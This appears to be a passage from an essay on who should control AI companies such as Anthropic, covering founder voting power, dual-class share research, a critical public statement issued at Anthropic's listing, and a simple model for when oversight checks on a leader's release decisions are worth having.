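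Amodei has spoken most directly about legitimacy. When CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." In a January 2026 essay, he listed AI companies among the organisations that might misuse powerful AI to seize power. Ten months later, he and his co-founders gained a majority of Anthropic's general shareholder vote. He can fairly reply that he shares power with them and with the Trust, but the public did not elect the co-founders or the trustees either.

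### Founder control in company law

Company lawyers have argued about founders' power for much longer, usually with profit in mind. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defend it in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), arguing that an entrepreneur may see value in a plan that investors cannot yet recognise, and that even honest, capable investors may stop the plan too early. Control lets the founder finish it, and if it works, all shareholders gain in proportion to their holdings. Henry Ford's career fits their argument. He left two early car ventures after disagreements with his backers and built the Model T at a third company, where he had obtained a majority.

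In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel argue against letting founders keep extra votes indefinitely, and propose sunset clauses to end them. A dual-class company has shares with different voting rights. They accept that a founder may be the best leader when a company lists, but argue that this advantage tends to fade as technology changes and the founder ages or passes control to heirs. The founder also has little reason to give up control when it stops being useful. Suppose he owns 10% of a $100 billion company that would be worth $110 billion without his control. Giving up control would earn him $1 billion, so if being in charge is worth $2 billion to him, he will keep it, and the other shareholders will forgo $9 billion.

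The evidence on share values mostly supports Bebchuk and Kastiel's point about time:

- Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the SEC, reported in 2018 on 157 dual-class companies that had listed over about 15 years. Seven or more years after listing, those with permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to those whose extra votes had an expiry date.
- Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched American dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of shares. The dual-class companies were worth more when they listed, but the premium disappeared within roughly six to nine years.
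- Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar decline. As dual-class companies matured, their profit margins, innovation and productivity fell behind those of comparable companies.

Some evidence supports leaving founders in control. The index company MSCI found that shares in companies with unequal voting rights beat the wider market in the ten years to August 2017. Large technology companies did very well in that period, and several of them have controlling founders, so the result may reflect the industry more than the voting rights. Founders also choose their own share structures, and those who can demand extra votes often run companies that investors already want most.

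None of these studies measures safety. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and leaves out harm to other people unless the company will have to pay for it. A founder who gave up profit to hold back a dangerous model would look like a failure in this research. The studies also compare founders with ordinary shareholders, whereas the alternative at Anthropic or OpenAI is a body with no financial stake. Fortune counts only three companies that have ever let guardians of a mission overrule investors, which is too few for statistical analysis. Even if the decline after seven years applied to safety, it would give little guidance about AI companies, because their models improve greatly within a single year.

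### Public legitimacy and the *MisAnthropic Statement*

Whether founders or trustees have the final say, a small private group makes the decisions. Critics who care about legitimacy object to both arrangements because the people who would bear the risk can remove neither group. A private company also decides which risks get priority. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains that Anthropic's safety policy has always concentrated on possible future catastrophes at the expense of harm that chatbots can already do. Anthropic's founders may have good reasons for their priorities, but voters never had a chance to weigh those reasons.

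On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges. It calls on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

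Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". According to Mint, the centre also alleges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI bills in California and New York. In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre emphasised how unusual the coalition was. It includes the economist Oliver Hart, who helped develop the theory of amoral drift, and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Katharina Pistor. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, signed alongside campaigners who want to pause it.

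The coalition is broad, which makes the statement hard to dismiss as one faction's complaint but also explains why it proposes so few remedies. People who want AI developers to stop and people who want them to speed up could agree that Anthropic should not have this much power, but probably not on who should have it instead. Some signatories have ties to rivals. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Hendrycks has advised xAI. The word "quietly" in the charge about weakened pledges seems unfair, since Anthropic published its new policy and the press covered it immediately.

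Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the statement itself. Hindustan Times reported that Coxon joined a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing and called for a ban on self-improving AI. A week later, according to Head Topics, Amodei denied a report that he favoured handing human decisions to AI and said he had long argued for governing AI through legitimate democratic processes.

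His dispute with the Pentagon shows why that is difficult. An elected government wanted to use the models in ways a private executive considered wrong, and many people who distrust AI companies were glad he refused. Laws passed by a legislature and open to challenge in court could bind both the government and the executive. Until such laws exist, demanding democratic control can in practice mean giving a president more power over the company.

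### Which mistake is worse

Much of the disagreement depends on whether people are more afraid of a bad leader with free hands or a good one whom somebody overrules. A simple calculation separates the parts. Let *p* be the chance that the leader makes a dangerous decision. A check stops a fraction *s* of the dangerous decisions but wrongly overrules a fraction *w* of the good ones. If an unstopped dangerous decision does harm *B*, and overruling a good one does harm *G*, the check is worth having when

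*p* × *s* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *w* × *G*.

Suppose the leader is wrong 10% of the time, and the check stops half of the bad decisions and a tenth of the good ones. Out of every 100 decisions, the check then stops 5 bad ones and 9 good ones on average, so it helps only if a bad decision does more than 1.8 times as much harm as blocking a good one. If the leader is wrong 30% of the time, the check helps even when a bad decision does only about half as much harm as blocking a good one.

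People who know and admire a founder will tend to think the founder is unlikely to act badly. But they should still want a check if the harm it might prevent includes a permanent loss of human control, and wrongly overruling a good founder would only cause a few weeks' delay. Their best counterargument is that wrongly overruling a good founder can also do great harm. For example, investors who replace a board could force a careful founder to release a dangerous model.

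This suggests giving overseers the power to stop a release but not to order one, and preventing investors from overruling either the overseers or a founder who wants to wait. A release would then need agreement from both the founder and the overseers, which would stop a reckless founder from going ahead alone and protect a careful one from being forced to release. Less careful competitors could still gain from the delay, unless rules applied the same pause to every developer.

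Dismissal is harder to design, because overseers who can remove a reckless leader can also remove a careful one. The rules could let them dismiss a chief executive by a simple majority for misleading them, but require a larger majority if they only disagreed with a decision. A founder who asks for trust has little reason to object to losing the job for lying. The overseers would need their own access to company records to prove that the chief executive had misled them.
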